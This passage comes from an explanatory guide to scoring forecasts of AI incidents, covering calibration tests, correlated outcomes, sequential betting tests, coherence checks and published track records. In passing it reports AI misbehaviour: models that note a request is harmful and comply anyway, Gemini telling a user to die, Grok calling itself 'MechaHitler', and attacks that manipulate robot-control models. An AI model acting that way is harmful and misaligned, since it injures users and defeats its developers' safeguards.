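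The bias remains even with a few hundred forecasts. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions in 15 bins each time, and repeatedly measured substantial errors. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Putting an equal number of forecasts in each bin reduces the bias, as does estimating the bias in each bin and subtracting it. Very wide bins can make the measured error too low, because overconfident and underconfident forecasts in the same bin cancel out.

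*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids bins. It fits a correction to one part of the data and measures how much that correction improves the forecasts in another part. On average this understates the true error, so the method is unlikely to find miscalibration where there is none, but it needs far more data than an annual list contains. A report that gives expected calibration error for a short list should also give the value that perfect calibration would produce on the same list with the same bins.

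### Spiegelhalter's test

A test introduced by the statistician David Spiegelhalter in 1986 needs no bins. Even someone who knows an event's true probability *p* should expect a squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), as explained earlier. The test compares the squared errors a forecaster made with the total that her own probabilities imply:

*z* = [sum of (*p* − *y*)² − sum of *p*(1 − *p*)] ÷ √[sum of *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)²]

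As before, *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For Dana:

- Her squared errors add up to 1.5225.
- Her probabilities imply a total of 1.7275.
- The standard deviation, the square root at the bottom of the formula, is 0.624.
- So *z* = (1.5225 − 1.7275) ÷ 0.624 = −0.33.

If the forecasts are calibrated and there are enough of them, *z* approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±2 would be surprising. A large positive value means the forecaster did worse than her confidence implied, which usually indicates overconfidence. A large negative value indicates underconfidence. Dana's −0.33 is unremarkable, since a calibrated forecaster would score at least that far from zero about three times in four. If her failed 80% forecast had come true, *z* would have been −1.29.

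A *z* near zero shows that her total squared error was about as large as her probabilities implied. It doesn't show that each probability was right, and with ten forecasts the test would probably detect only gross errors. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) calls the test a robust measure of calibration, whereas *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) says it gives only an overall result and can't locate the errors. The second description is fairer, because some large errors leave *z* at zero.

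Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to each of 100 events and 80% to each of another 100. The middle column below shows this section's first check, which is the difference between the number of events that happened and the sum of the probabilities, divided by the standard deviation of that difference.

| How often the 20% and 80% events happen | *z* for the total count | Spiegelhalter's *z* |
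|---|---|---|
| 30% and 90% (forecasts too low) | 3.5 | 0 |
| 30% and 70% (overconfident) | 0 | 3.5 |
| 10% and 90% (underconfident) | 0 | −3.5 |

In the top row, the extra events make the 20% forecasts look worse and the 80% forecasts look better by the same amount, so Spiegelhalter's test detects nothing. The total count detects the extra events but misses the other two faults, so a scorer should run both tests. With a longer record, testing each subject separately is also worthwhile, because opposite errors in two subjects can cancel out. Spiegelhalter's test doesn't work for someone who forecasts 50% every time, because its numerator and denominator are both zero.

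Both tests assume that the events are independent. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, written for bank supervisors, gives an example where mild correlation between loans raises the probability of a bad year from 0.7% to 11.1%. An older alternative, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, also needs bins, and the medical checklist in *Calibration* advises against it.

### Checking prediction intervals

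The basic check for interval forecasts is whether the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals matches the stated level. Checking only one level can miss errors at another. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed at an American wind farm, using 5,136 forecasts from each. A standard time-series method had the best coverage of the three at the 90% level, with 90.4% of outcomes inside its intervals. But its 50% intervals contained 55.6% of outcomes, while the other two methods were within about a percentage point of 50%.

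Coverage also doesn't show whether the actual counts that missed the forecast ranges fell above or below them. The probability integral transform, or PIT, does. It is the probability the forecaster gave to a count no higher than the one that occurred. The forecaster in the previous section with a median of 310 put 75% of her probability at or below 355 and 95% at or below 500. If her probability is spread evenly between those two points, the actual count of 362 has a PIT value of about 76%. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

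Authors who publish a median, a 50% interval and a 90% interval divide the scale into six slots, and the scorer only has to note which slot each count falls into. These are invented results for 40 counts:

| Forecaster | Below 5% | 5–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–95% | Above 95% | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 50% | 90% |
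| Overconfident | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 30% | 65% |
| Underconfident | 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| Forecasts too low | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 40% | 80% |

To draw a histogram, the scorer divides the number in each slot by the slot's width. A calibrated forecaster's histogram is then flat. Intervals that are too narrow produce a U, because too many counts land at the extremes, and intervals that are too wide produce a hump. Forecasts that are too low produce a slope rising to the right. A forecaster who makes this last error looks overconfident if the scorer checks only coverage, and she might widen her intervals in both directions when she should move them up.

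A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient, as the four simulated forecasters in the first section showed. With few forecasts, a histogram is also as sensitive to the choice of bins as a reliability diagram is. The scorer can instead sort the PIT values and plot the share that falls below each level. For a calibrated forecaster, this cumulative plot follows the diagonal. Gneiting and colleagues consider it adequate for small samples if the departures from the diagonal are large.

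Small counts need an adjustment because the PIT is designed for quantities that can take any value. For example, a Poisson forecast with a mean of 0.8 incidents a month gives a 45% probability to zero incidents and 36% to one, so the lowest possible PIT value is 45%. Even if the forecast were perfect, the left side of the histogram would be empty and the forecasts would seem too low. The remedy is to spread each month's weight evenly over the range of probability its count occupies. A month with no incidents then counts as a block from 0% to 45%, and a month with one incident as a block from 45% to 81%. The adjustment hardly matters for an annual total of around 300, because any single count has a very small probability.

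Coverage has a similar problem, because no interval starting at zero has a probability of exactly 90% under this forecast. An interval of 0–1 should contain 81% of the counts, and an interval of 0–2 should contain 95%. The scorer should therefore compare coverage with the interval's actual probability rather than with 90%.

### Correcting future forecasts

If a long record shows a consistent fault, the forecaster can correct for it. The usual method works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and fits a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes by logistic regression:

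corrected log-odds = intercept + slope × stated log-odds

A slope below 1 moves the probabilities towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a slope above 1 moves them away from 50%. A positive intercept raises every probability. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.6, a forecast of 90% becomes 79%, 70% becomes 62% and 5% becomes 15%. Judges' errors may explain part of a low slope, since wrong verdicts also make a forecaster look overconfident.

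Dana's ten forecasts are too few to show how she should adjust her probabilities. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.64 and an intercept of −0.76, and would change her 90% to 95%, 60% to 48%, and 5% to 0.4%. If her 90% event had not happened, the slope would have been 0.64, and the line would have raised her 5% to 7%. Since a single outcome determines whether the line makes her forecasts bolder or more cautious, she should leave them unchanged.

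If Dana were calibrated and kept making forecasts like these, she would need about 120 of them to bring the standard error of the slope down to 0.2. At ten a year, that would take twelve years. Until then, she could pool her record with those of colleagues who forecast in the same way, or fit only the slope or only the intercept. The checklist in *Calibration* similarly advises people building medical models from small samples to use simpler methods or not develop a model at all.

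The forecaster should test any correction on forecasts that weren't used to fit it, because a correction fitted to past outcomes will almost always seem to improve the forecasts of those outcomes. The simplest way is to publish next year's original and corrected forecasts side by side and score both. If the corrected forecasts do worse, the forecaster should drop the correction.

Forecasters can correct forecasts of counts in the same way, by shifting the centre and changing the width. Siegert made both corrections to 27 years of European summer temperature forecasts. He first removed a warm bias of 0.64 degrees, then fitted a formula that multiplied the forecasts' variance by 2.1 and subtracted a small constant. The second step improved the continuous ranked probability score only from 0.138 to 0.136, even on the years he had used to fit the formula.

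The modellers who forecast 438 incidents for 2026 had made four earlier forecasts, and the actual counts were higher every time, by 5% to 24% and by about 14% on average. Four misses in the same direction suggest a real bias, and adding 14% to the 2026 forecast would give about 500. But much of the 2025 miss probably came from incidents missing from their 2024 data. If they fill that gap and also add 14%, they will correct part of the same error twice.

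## What a few linked forecasts of rare events can show

Most annual lists contain about ten forecasts, too few for the calibration tests to detect an ordinary mistake in the stated confidence.

### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a forecaster keeps saying 70% about independent events that really happen 60% of the time. A scorer wants a test that wrongly accuses a calibrated forecaster no more than 5% of the time and catches this one 80% of the time. (Statisticians call the second figure the test's power.) NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a handbook for engineers who monitor defect rates, gives the number of forecasts needed:

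*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₀ is the stated probability and *p*₁ the true one. The first term in the brackets sets how far the observed share must be from 70% for the test to reject the stated probability. The second adds enough margin that the test will reject it four times in five if the true probability is 60%. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% detection rate. For this forecaster the terms are 0.898 and 0.412, so *n* = 1.310² ÷ 0.01, or about 172. Making that many forecasts at 70% would take about 17 years at ten a year. NIST's correction for events coming in whole numbers raises *n* to 182.

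| Stated | True | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 676 |
| 70% | 60% | 172 |
| 70% | 50% | 44 |
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 90% | 70% | 24 |

Detecting an error half as large takes roughly four times as many forecasts. With only ten forecasts at 70%, the test rejects the stated confidence if three or fewer events happen, and a forecaster whose events happen 60% of the time has only a 5.5% chance of failing it. Passing is therefore almost no evidence against an error of ten percentage points.

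Prediction intervals have the same problem. The modellers widened their 90% intervals until all three test years fell inside, but intervals with only a 50% chance of containing each year's count would contain all three one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125).

With ten 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster has a 7% chance of three or more misses and a 1.3% chance of four or more, so a test at the 5% level requires at least four misses to reject calibration. If the intervals really cover 70%, this test detects the overconfidence only 35% of the time. Lowering the threshold to three misses raises the detection rate to 62%, but also wrongly flags 7% of calibrated forecasters. With 25 intervals and a threshold of six or more misses, the test detects the same overconfidence 81% of the time and stays within the 5% level.

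### When one event settles several forecasts

All these figures assume that the outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of incident forecasts. Failure-First's diagram of how its forecasts for 2027 depend on one another connects seven of the eight. For example, more humanoid robots in use make an injury more likely, and an injury would set off the insurance disputes that another forecast predicts. Changes in reporting can also link outcomes. If a new law makes companies disclose cases they used to keep quiet, forecasts about fraud, robots and sabotage can all come true in one year without any change in how often such incidents happen.

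Let ρ be the correlation between any two outcomes on a list, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always come out the same way. Linking the outcomes multiplies the variance of the observed share by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. A list of *n* linked forecasts is therefore worth only

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 10 ÷ 3.7, or about 2.7. At that rate the 172 forecasts would take 64 years to collect. Making the list longer hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand forecasts for the same year are worth no more than 3.3.

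In their paper on pitfalls, Paleka and colleagues give an example of how such a correlation arises. Someone secretly flips a fair coin to decide whether every later flip will land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. To anyone who doesn't know the result, each later flip still has a 50% chance of heads, so a forecaster who says 50% every time is calibrated. But the later flips share a hidden cause, which gives any two of them a correlation of 1/9, and ten of them provide only as much information as five independent flips. Nine or ten out of ten come out the same way about 2% of the time when the flips are independent, but 10% of the time when they are linked in this way. A scorer who treats such a result as evidence of miscalibration and ignores the link will therefore wrongly fault calibrated forecasters about five times as often as expected.

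Nobody can measure ρ from a single list, because one year provides only one set of shared causes. A rough substitute is to identify, before the year begins, the forecasts that a single event or rule change could settle together, and to count each such group as one or two forecasts. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't solve the problem, because a hundred people forecasting the same ten incidents still have only ten outcomes between them.

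### Pooling years and checking every January

Forecasting for more years provides more information than adding forecasts to a single year's list, because each year brings a partly new set of causes. If the correlation is 0.3 within a year and zero between years, twenty forecasts for one year provide as much information as 3.0 independent ones, while ten forecasts in each of two years provide as much as 5.4. Paleka and colleagues recommend evaluating forecasters over several separate periods for this reason, and add that the forecasts should have different starting dates as well as different deadlines. Writing a new list each January meets both conditions.

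An ordinary 5% test is designed to be run once, on a number of forecasts fixed in advance. People who pool years will want to rerun it each time they add one. If they do this for ten years, and the record grows by the same amount each year, they have about a 19% chance of wrongly concluding at least once that a calibrated forecaster is miscalibrated.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, offer a test that allows any number of looks. It works like a bet against the forecaster. The scorer starts with a stake of 1 and, before each outcome, writes down a rival probability *q* that reflects a suspected fault. If the forecaster stated *p*, the stake is multiplied by *q*/*p* if the event happens and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. If *p* is right, the expected multiplier is

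*p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

so the scorer can't expect to gain by betting against a calibrated forecaster. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the betting goes on. The scorer can look every January, or every day, and declare the forecaster miscalibrated as soon as the stake gets there.

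Suppose Dana's scorer suspects that her ten forecasts from earlier sections were overconfident, and bets on the correction that lowers 90% to 79% and 70% to 62%. Her failed 80% forecast multiplies the stake by 1.52, but most of the other outcomes shrink it, and it ends the year at 0.66. The first year therefore gives slight evidence against overconfidence, and the next year's betting starts from 0.66.

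This freedom reduces statistical power somewhat. If events forecast at 70% happen 60% of the time and the scorer bets on exactly that rate, it takes about 200 forecasts for the stake to have an 80% chance of reaching 20. A test for overconfidence alone, with a single planned look, needs about 136 forecasts for the same chance of detecting it.

The multiplication also assumes that each outcome adds new information. Events forecast for the same year share causes, so it is safer to average the year's ten multipliers and then multiply the yearly averages. The average is a fair bet however the events are linked. It is also very cautious, giving 0.97 for Dana instead of 0.66.

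Overlapping forecasts need another precaution. A group that publishes a two-year forecast every year makes the second before the first has been settled. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes a remedy. For two-year forecasts, the scorer keeps one stake for odd years and another for even years, averages the highest value each has reached, and waits for that average to reach about 38 instead of 20.

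Grob and colleagues used these tests on inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, and found that the failures came in episodes. One family of models was badly overconfident around the financial crisis in the United States and again when euro-area inflation surged after the pandemic. Tests on the whole record often missed failures like these. Incident forecasts could easily follow the same pattern, predicting too few incidents while reporting expands and too many once it levels off, and the errors would cancel out if both periods were pooled.

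Scorers can use similar methods to judge which of two forecasters is better, rather than whether either is calibrated. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) builds the bet from the difference between the two forecasters' scores. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives a range for the average difference in scores that stays valid however often scorers recalculate it.

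### Finding contradictions before the year begins

A set of forecasts is coherent if some single assignment of probabilities could produce all of them. Readers can check this on the day of publication. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list ten such checks, of which these are the most useful for an annual list:

| Forecasts | Rule |
|---|---|
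| An event, and its not happening | The two add up to 100% |
| More than 300 incidents, and more than 400 | The second can't be likelier than the first |
| Both A and B | No likelier than the less likely of the two, and at least A + B − 100% |
| At least one of A and B | No less likely than the likelier of the two, and at most A + B |

The last two rules hold however closely A and B are linked.

The revised Failure-First set fails a check of this kind. Its eight ranges have low ends of 75%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 50%, 45%, 45% and 45%. These add up to 4.40, so the expected number of confirmations is at least 4.40. The authors count the eight forecasts as seven, so the most lenient adjustment is to drop the most likely one, which lowers the total to 3.65.

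They also published a separate table for the whole set:

| Outcome | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| At least 1 of 7 confirmed | 85–92% |
| At least 3 | 40–55% |
| At least 5 | 15–25% |
| All 7 | 5–10% |

An expected number can be recovered from a table like this, because it equals the probability of at least one confirmation, plus the probability of at least two, and so on up to seven. (A year with three confirmations counts once in each of the first three.) The table skips "at least 2", but that can't be likelier than "at least 1", and the same goes for the other gaps. Taking the top of every range and filling every gap as generously as possible gives

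0.92 + 0.92 + 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 3.54

The table therefore allows at most about 3.5 confirmations, while the individual forecasts imply at least 3.65. The gap is small only because both figures use the assumptions most favourable to agreement. With the midpoints of the ranges, the individual forecasts imply about 4.2 confirmations even if the most likely event is left out, while a smooth reading of the table gives about 2.8.

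Dependence between the forecast events could explain some of the rows. If seven events at those low ends were independent, at least one would happen 99.5% of the time and all seven only 1% of the time. Strong links between them could account for the stated 85–92% and 5–10%. But links change only how much the total number of events varies, not its expected value. Suppose two events each have a 60% chance. If they always happen together, there is a 60% chance of two events and a 40% chance of none, which averages 1.2. If they overlap as little as possible, there is a 20% chance of two and an 80% chance of exactly one, which also averages 1.2.

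Two of the forecasts are in looser tension. Failure-First says that gaps in insurance policies mean "guaranteed litigation" after any significant injury caused by AI, and a publicly reported coverage dispute over an injury is enough to confirm its insurance forecast. The insurance forecast should then be nearly as likely as the injury forecast, or likelier, since it can also come true in other ways. Failure-First gives it 50–65%, against 60–75% for the injury forecast. These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the ranges overlap, an injury in December 2027 might not reach the insurers until 2028, and a near miss can confirm the injury forecast without leading to a claim. The discrepancy is still worth raising while the forecasts can be revised.

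Incoherence has a guaranteed cost. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that gets a better total score whatever happens, under any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose someone gives 50% to "at least 300 incidents" and 60% to "at least 400". Changing both to 55% improves the total Brier score in every case:

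| Count | Total for 50% and 60% | Total for 55% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 300 | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| 300–399 | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| 400 or more | 0.410 | 0.405 |

Passing the check is weaker evidence, since even Ada's forecast of 30% for every event could pass it. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent language models tended to get better Brier scores later, though some checks predicted the scores well and others hardly at all. Adjusting one model's forecasts to pass particular checks didn't make them more accurate.

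Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. They trained a second model to reconcile the first model's forecasts on a group of related questions, given its reasoning on each. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82–90%. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A person who finds a contradiction in her own list should probably ask which of the two forecasts she had better reasons for, rather than adjust both equally.

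### Forecasts of 1%

Suppose an author lists twenty independent disasters and gives each a 1% chance of happening that year. If she is right, there is an 82% chance that none will happen (0.99²⁰). If the true chance of each is 5%, there is still a 36% chance that none will happen (0.95²⁰). A year without any of the disasters is therefore only 2.3 times as likely if her figure is right as if the true figure is 5%. Two or more disasters would be good grounds to doubt her, since the chance of that is 1.7% if she is right. But even if the true figure is 5%, there is only a 26% chance of two or more.

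If 300 items pass a test without a failure, an inspector can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, according to *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a Process Excellence Network trade column for quality inspectors. A failure rate of 1% would produce such a run less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). In general, *n* trials without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence. At twenty forecasts a year, reaching 300 would take fifteen years, and supporting a claim of 0.1% would take 3,000 forecasts.

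In expectation, too, the log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to differences between small probabilities. Suppose events have a true chance of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. Her expected Brier score is 0.000081 (0.8%) worse than that of a forecaster who says 1%, while her expected log score is 0.014 (25%) worse. When one of the events happens, saying 0.1% instead of 1% worsens the Brier score about as much as saying 71.3% instead of 70% for an event that doesn't happen. If a list includes both rare and common events, the scorer should therefore report the log score for the rare ones separately.

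Neither score can show which forecaster is better if no event occurs. After a hundred forecasts with a true chance of 1%, there is a 37% chance that no event has occurred, and in that case the person who said 0.1% will be ahead on both scores.

### Events that have never happened

Many of the incidents that people most want forecasts of have a past frequency of zero. In its March 2026 baseline, Failure-First reports no confirmed case of an attacker causing an autonomous vehicle incident by manipulating the vehicle's AI, and none of several other events it predicts for 2027.

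A record with no events doesn't justify a forecast of 0%. Five years without an event are compatible, at the 95% level, with an annual chance as high as 45%, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. For a single estimate, forecasters often use a rule from Laplace that adds one imaginary year with the event and one without. In this case it gives 1/7, or about 14%.

The weak point is the choice of what to count. If the forecaster starts the record twenty years earlier, the rule gives 1/27, or 4%. For a technology that is spreading quickly, years are a poor unit anyway, and it makes more sense to count robot-hours or rides. The equivalent rule is then

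chance of at least one event = next year's use ÷ (all past use + next year's use)

If use doubles every year, next year's use will be about as large as all past use combined, and the rule gives about 50%. The same clean record can therefore give a base rate of 4%, 14% or 50%. The last rule also tends to overestimate the probability. It treats every possible rate as equally plausible in advance, including rates far higher than anyone would believe, even though some things have never happened because they are very hard to do.

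So the forecaster should state the base rate, the unit and the starting date, and then explain why her forecast differs from that rate. Failure-First's reason is mainly laboratory evidence that attacks on robot-control models succeed. A reader can accept that evidence and still be unsure how many people will attempt such attacks. The scorer should calculate skill against more than one of these baselines, because a 30% forecast is well above a 4% baseline but below a 50% one.

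### Judging forecasters only on disasters

People tend to ask who predicted a disaster only after it has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

Judging forecasts this way favours people who always predict disaster. Suppose two people forecast the same hundred possible disasters, of which five happen. One gives each disaster a 5% chance, and the other gives each one 60%.

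| Forecaster | Mean Brier score on the five that happened | Mean Brier score on all hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 5% | 0.903 | 0.048 |
| Always says 60% | 0.160 | 0.350 |

The alarmist scores much better on the five disasters but much worse on the full list. Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation of numerical forecasts, which compared a forecaster who used all the available information correctly with an "extremist" who used the same information but added a large constant to every forecast. The extremist's average error was about four times as large over all 10,000 cases (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35).

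The bias works against honest forecasters even when they have no competitors. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether it forecast demand well. If the shop checks only on such days, its forecasts will look too low even if they are calibrated.

Giving disasters extra weight has a similar effect. If a scorer counts a forecast ten times when the event happens and once when it doesn't, someone who believes 10% gets the best expected score by saying 53%, because (10 × 0.1) ÷ (10 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.53. A scorer who wants to look at part of a record can safely select forecasts by their stated probability, such as all those above 50%. A writer who praises someone for predicting a disaster should find out what else that person predicted.

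### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome. If an author gives a 60% chance to an attack on a certain kind of robot, and the manufacturers read the report and fix the weakness so that no attack happens, her score is 0.36, the same as if she had been wrong. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. In their main example, chipmakers instead helped a forecast come true by planning around Moore's Law, the prediction that chips would keep improving at a steady pace.

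Reflexivity also removes the guarantee that an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Suppose an incident has a 60% chance if the published forecast is 0%, and each percentage point in the forecast prompts precautions that lower that chance by half a point. Only a forecast of 40% is still correct once people have read it, since 60 − 20 = 40. Its expected Brier score is 0.2400. If the forecaster instead publishes 42.5%, the chance falls to 38.75% and the expected score improves slightly, to 0.2388. Overstating the risk a little helps because the extra precautions make the incident less likely, and so make the outcome easier to predict.

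An author can separate the warning from the prediction by making conditional forecasts. She could give an incident a 60% chance if the manufacturers haven't released a fix by 30 June and a 15% chance if they have. She still has to define the fix precisely. The score tests the forecast whose condition was met, but a good score doesn't prove that the fix worked, because manufacturers who release one may differ from those who don't in ways that affect the risk.

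Without such a condition, the forecast should count as a failure even if the author is sure her warning helped. Failure-First lists successful mitigation among the ways its injury forecast could fail, but anyone can claim afterwards that mitigation worked. A claim of prevention deserves separate credit if there is evidence for it, such as logs of an attack that the fix blocked.

Some authors can help their own forecasts come true. Failure-First gives a 60–75% chance that someone will document an AI system in public use that recognised a request as harmful in its written reasoning and complied anyway. Its authors had a paper on this behaviour ready to post and expected it to help others find such cases sooner. Publishing research is not improper, but it gives them some control over the result. A scorer should mark such forecasts and calculate the record with and without them.

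### Getting more evidence out of each year

The simplest remedy for short lists is to ask more questions with shorter deadlines, such as four quarterly forecasts in place of each annual one. If the chance is constant through the year, an annual 70% becomes 26% a quarter and an annual 60% becomes 20.5%. Telling those apart takes about 473 quarterly forecasts. These cover the same time as 118 annual forecasts, compared with the 172 needed when each forecast covers a full year. Making four times as many forecasts therefore saves only about a third of the time, and even that assumes the quarters are independent. The larger benefit is that the author gets her first feedback in April. Questions on new subjects that don't share causes with the old ones add more evidence than dividing the same year into shorter periods.

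Precursor events help most with rare disasters. A precursor is a more common event that can lead to the disaster, such as a near miss before an injury, or a thief's access to a developer's network before the theft of model weights. The author in the earlier example gives 1% to each of twenty disasters when the truth is 5%. If she makes the same fivefold error about twenty precursors that are ten times as common, she says 10% when the truth is 50%. Five or more precursors in a year would be enough to reject her forecasts at the 5% level, and that would happen more than 99% of the time. With the disasters themselves, a single year would be enough to reject her forecasts 26% of the time.

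A good record on precursors is still only indirect evidence. Sarma and colleagues warn that calibration in one domain doesn't guarantee calibration in another, and a forecaster may predict the number of near misses accurately but misjudge how many will end in injury. She can also publish the share she expects to end in injury. If she expects 30 near misses and thinks one in 50 leads to an injury, she expects 0.6 injuries, which implies a 45% chance of at least one. Readers can check the 30 every year and the one-in-50 as cases accumulate, and see which was wrong.

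An author can grade severity in the same way. A single forecast of a "catastrophic" AI-enabled fraud could be replaced with forecasts of 60% for a loss of at least $10 million in one case, 15% for at least $100 million and 2% for at least $1 billion. Some frauds will reach the lower thresholds within a few years, while the highest threshold still covers the catastrophe readers care about.

Scorers who care most about the largest losses can weight the thresholds, as long as they fix the weights in advance. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, and a largest loss of $150 million, the total is

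1 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.7225 + 10 × 0.0004 = 2.33

Lerch and colleagues recommend scores of this type, which stay proper because the weight depends on the threshold and not on what happened. But in most of their simulations, tests based on weighted scores were no better at identifying the superior forecaster than a test based on the ordinary log score. Weights can make a score reflect what readers fear, but they don't make up for having very few outcomes to score.

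## What published track records show

Forecasters have published and graded many predictions about AI, but very few about AI incidents. Most of the graded predictions are about AI progress, such as benchmark scores, revenues and what companies will release. They are the best available guide to how AI forecasters go wrong, though forecasters may make different errors when they predict harm.

### Incident forecasts with a verdict

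Few incident forecasts have both a published probability and a verdict. One that does is Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, a market on Rob Toews's prediction for 2025. Traders at one point gave the prediction a 40% chance. Toews judged it wrong, so a 40% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16.

In another example, Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters collectively gave this a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. Their Brier score is an almost perfect 0.0001, but the outcome favours their forecast over a 10% forecast by only 1.1 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.90).

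Other incident forecasts have been graded but gave no probability. The State of AI Report predicted that a deepfake or an attack by AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. The report's own grade was "partial", because AI risks reached the Security Council but no attack had prompted an emergency debate. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, predicted that deployed models would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, calls this a potential counterexample but leaves the verdict open, because the prediction covered only behaviour that users hadn't prompted and Grok's was partly prompted.

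There still seems to be no published set of probabilistic incident forecasts with every outcome settled. The Manifold list described earlier, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, comes closest. Its 13 prices add up to 6.85 expected incidents. If the events were independent, any total from four to ten would be compatible with those prices, and only a total outside that range would be grounds to doubt them. Even with every outcome settled, the list might therefore reveal little about whether the prices were right.

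Prediction markets also cover larger disasters, but most of the deadlines are years away. In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, traders gave these probabilities in 2025 for an AI-caused incident with $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. The last column shows the implied chance of such an incident in each year, given that none has happened before that year.

| Deadline | Probability by then | Implied chance in that year |
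|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 15% | – |
| End of 2026 | 34% | 22% |
| End of 2027 | 45% | 17% |
| End of 2028 | 53% | 15% |
| End of 2029 | 55% | 4% |
| End of 2030 | 71% | 36% |

The Manifold prices are coherent, since the probability never falls as the deadline gets later. But they imply a very safe 2029 followed by a very dangerous 2030. There is no obvious reason to expect that, and the pattern probably arose because few people had traded on those years. Metaculus forecasters gave a similar event an 80% chance of happening before 2032, close to what the Manifold prices imply. So far, this agreement is little evidence that either forecast is accurate, because both crowds read the same news and could make the same mistake.

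A narrower market, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, showed a 25% chance of an incident causing over $100 million in damage in 2026. It excludes systems that worked as designed and misuse by people, so the judge will have to decide what the developers intended as well as how much the damage cost.

### Hits and misses without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026) has the longest record. It grades 69 of its own forecasts, made from 2018 to 2025, almost all of them about AI progress, business or policy. It counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if partials get no credit, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they get full credit. The ten forecasts made in 2025 include two hits and five partials, so their success rate is 20% with no credit for partials and 70% with full credit.

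Since the authors gave no probabilities, none of these rates can show whether they were calibrated.

The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark, because most of their forecasts are about specific, unlikely events. "Predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing," they write. This is a good reason not to judge bold forecasts by their hit rate, and an even better reason to add probabilities. A forecaster who gave 15% to an event that most people put at 2% would get credit for boldness if it happened and lose little if it didn't.

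The defence also doesn't cover the whole list, because some of the forecasts were that things would stay much as they were. Four such forecasts were hits: that Nvidia's challengers would make no meaningful dent in its position, that Nvidia wouldn't complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments, and that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019.

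The authors publish a reason for each verdict and rightly advise readers to treat partials with suspicion. They predicted that a generative AI company would face an investigation over misuse in the 2024 American election, and graded it a partial with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." Elsewhere on the scorecard, they usually grade "not yet" as a miss. They also graded a forecast about data centres and the 2026 midterms before the elections took place.

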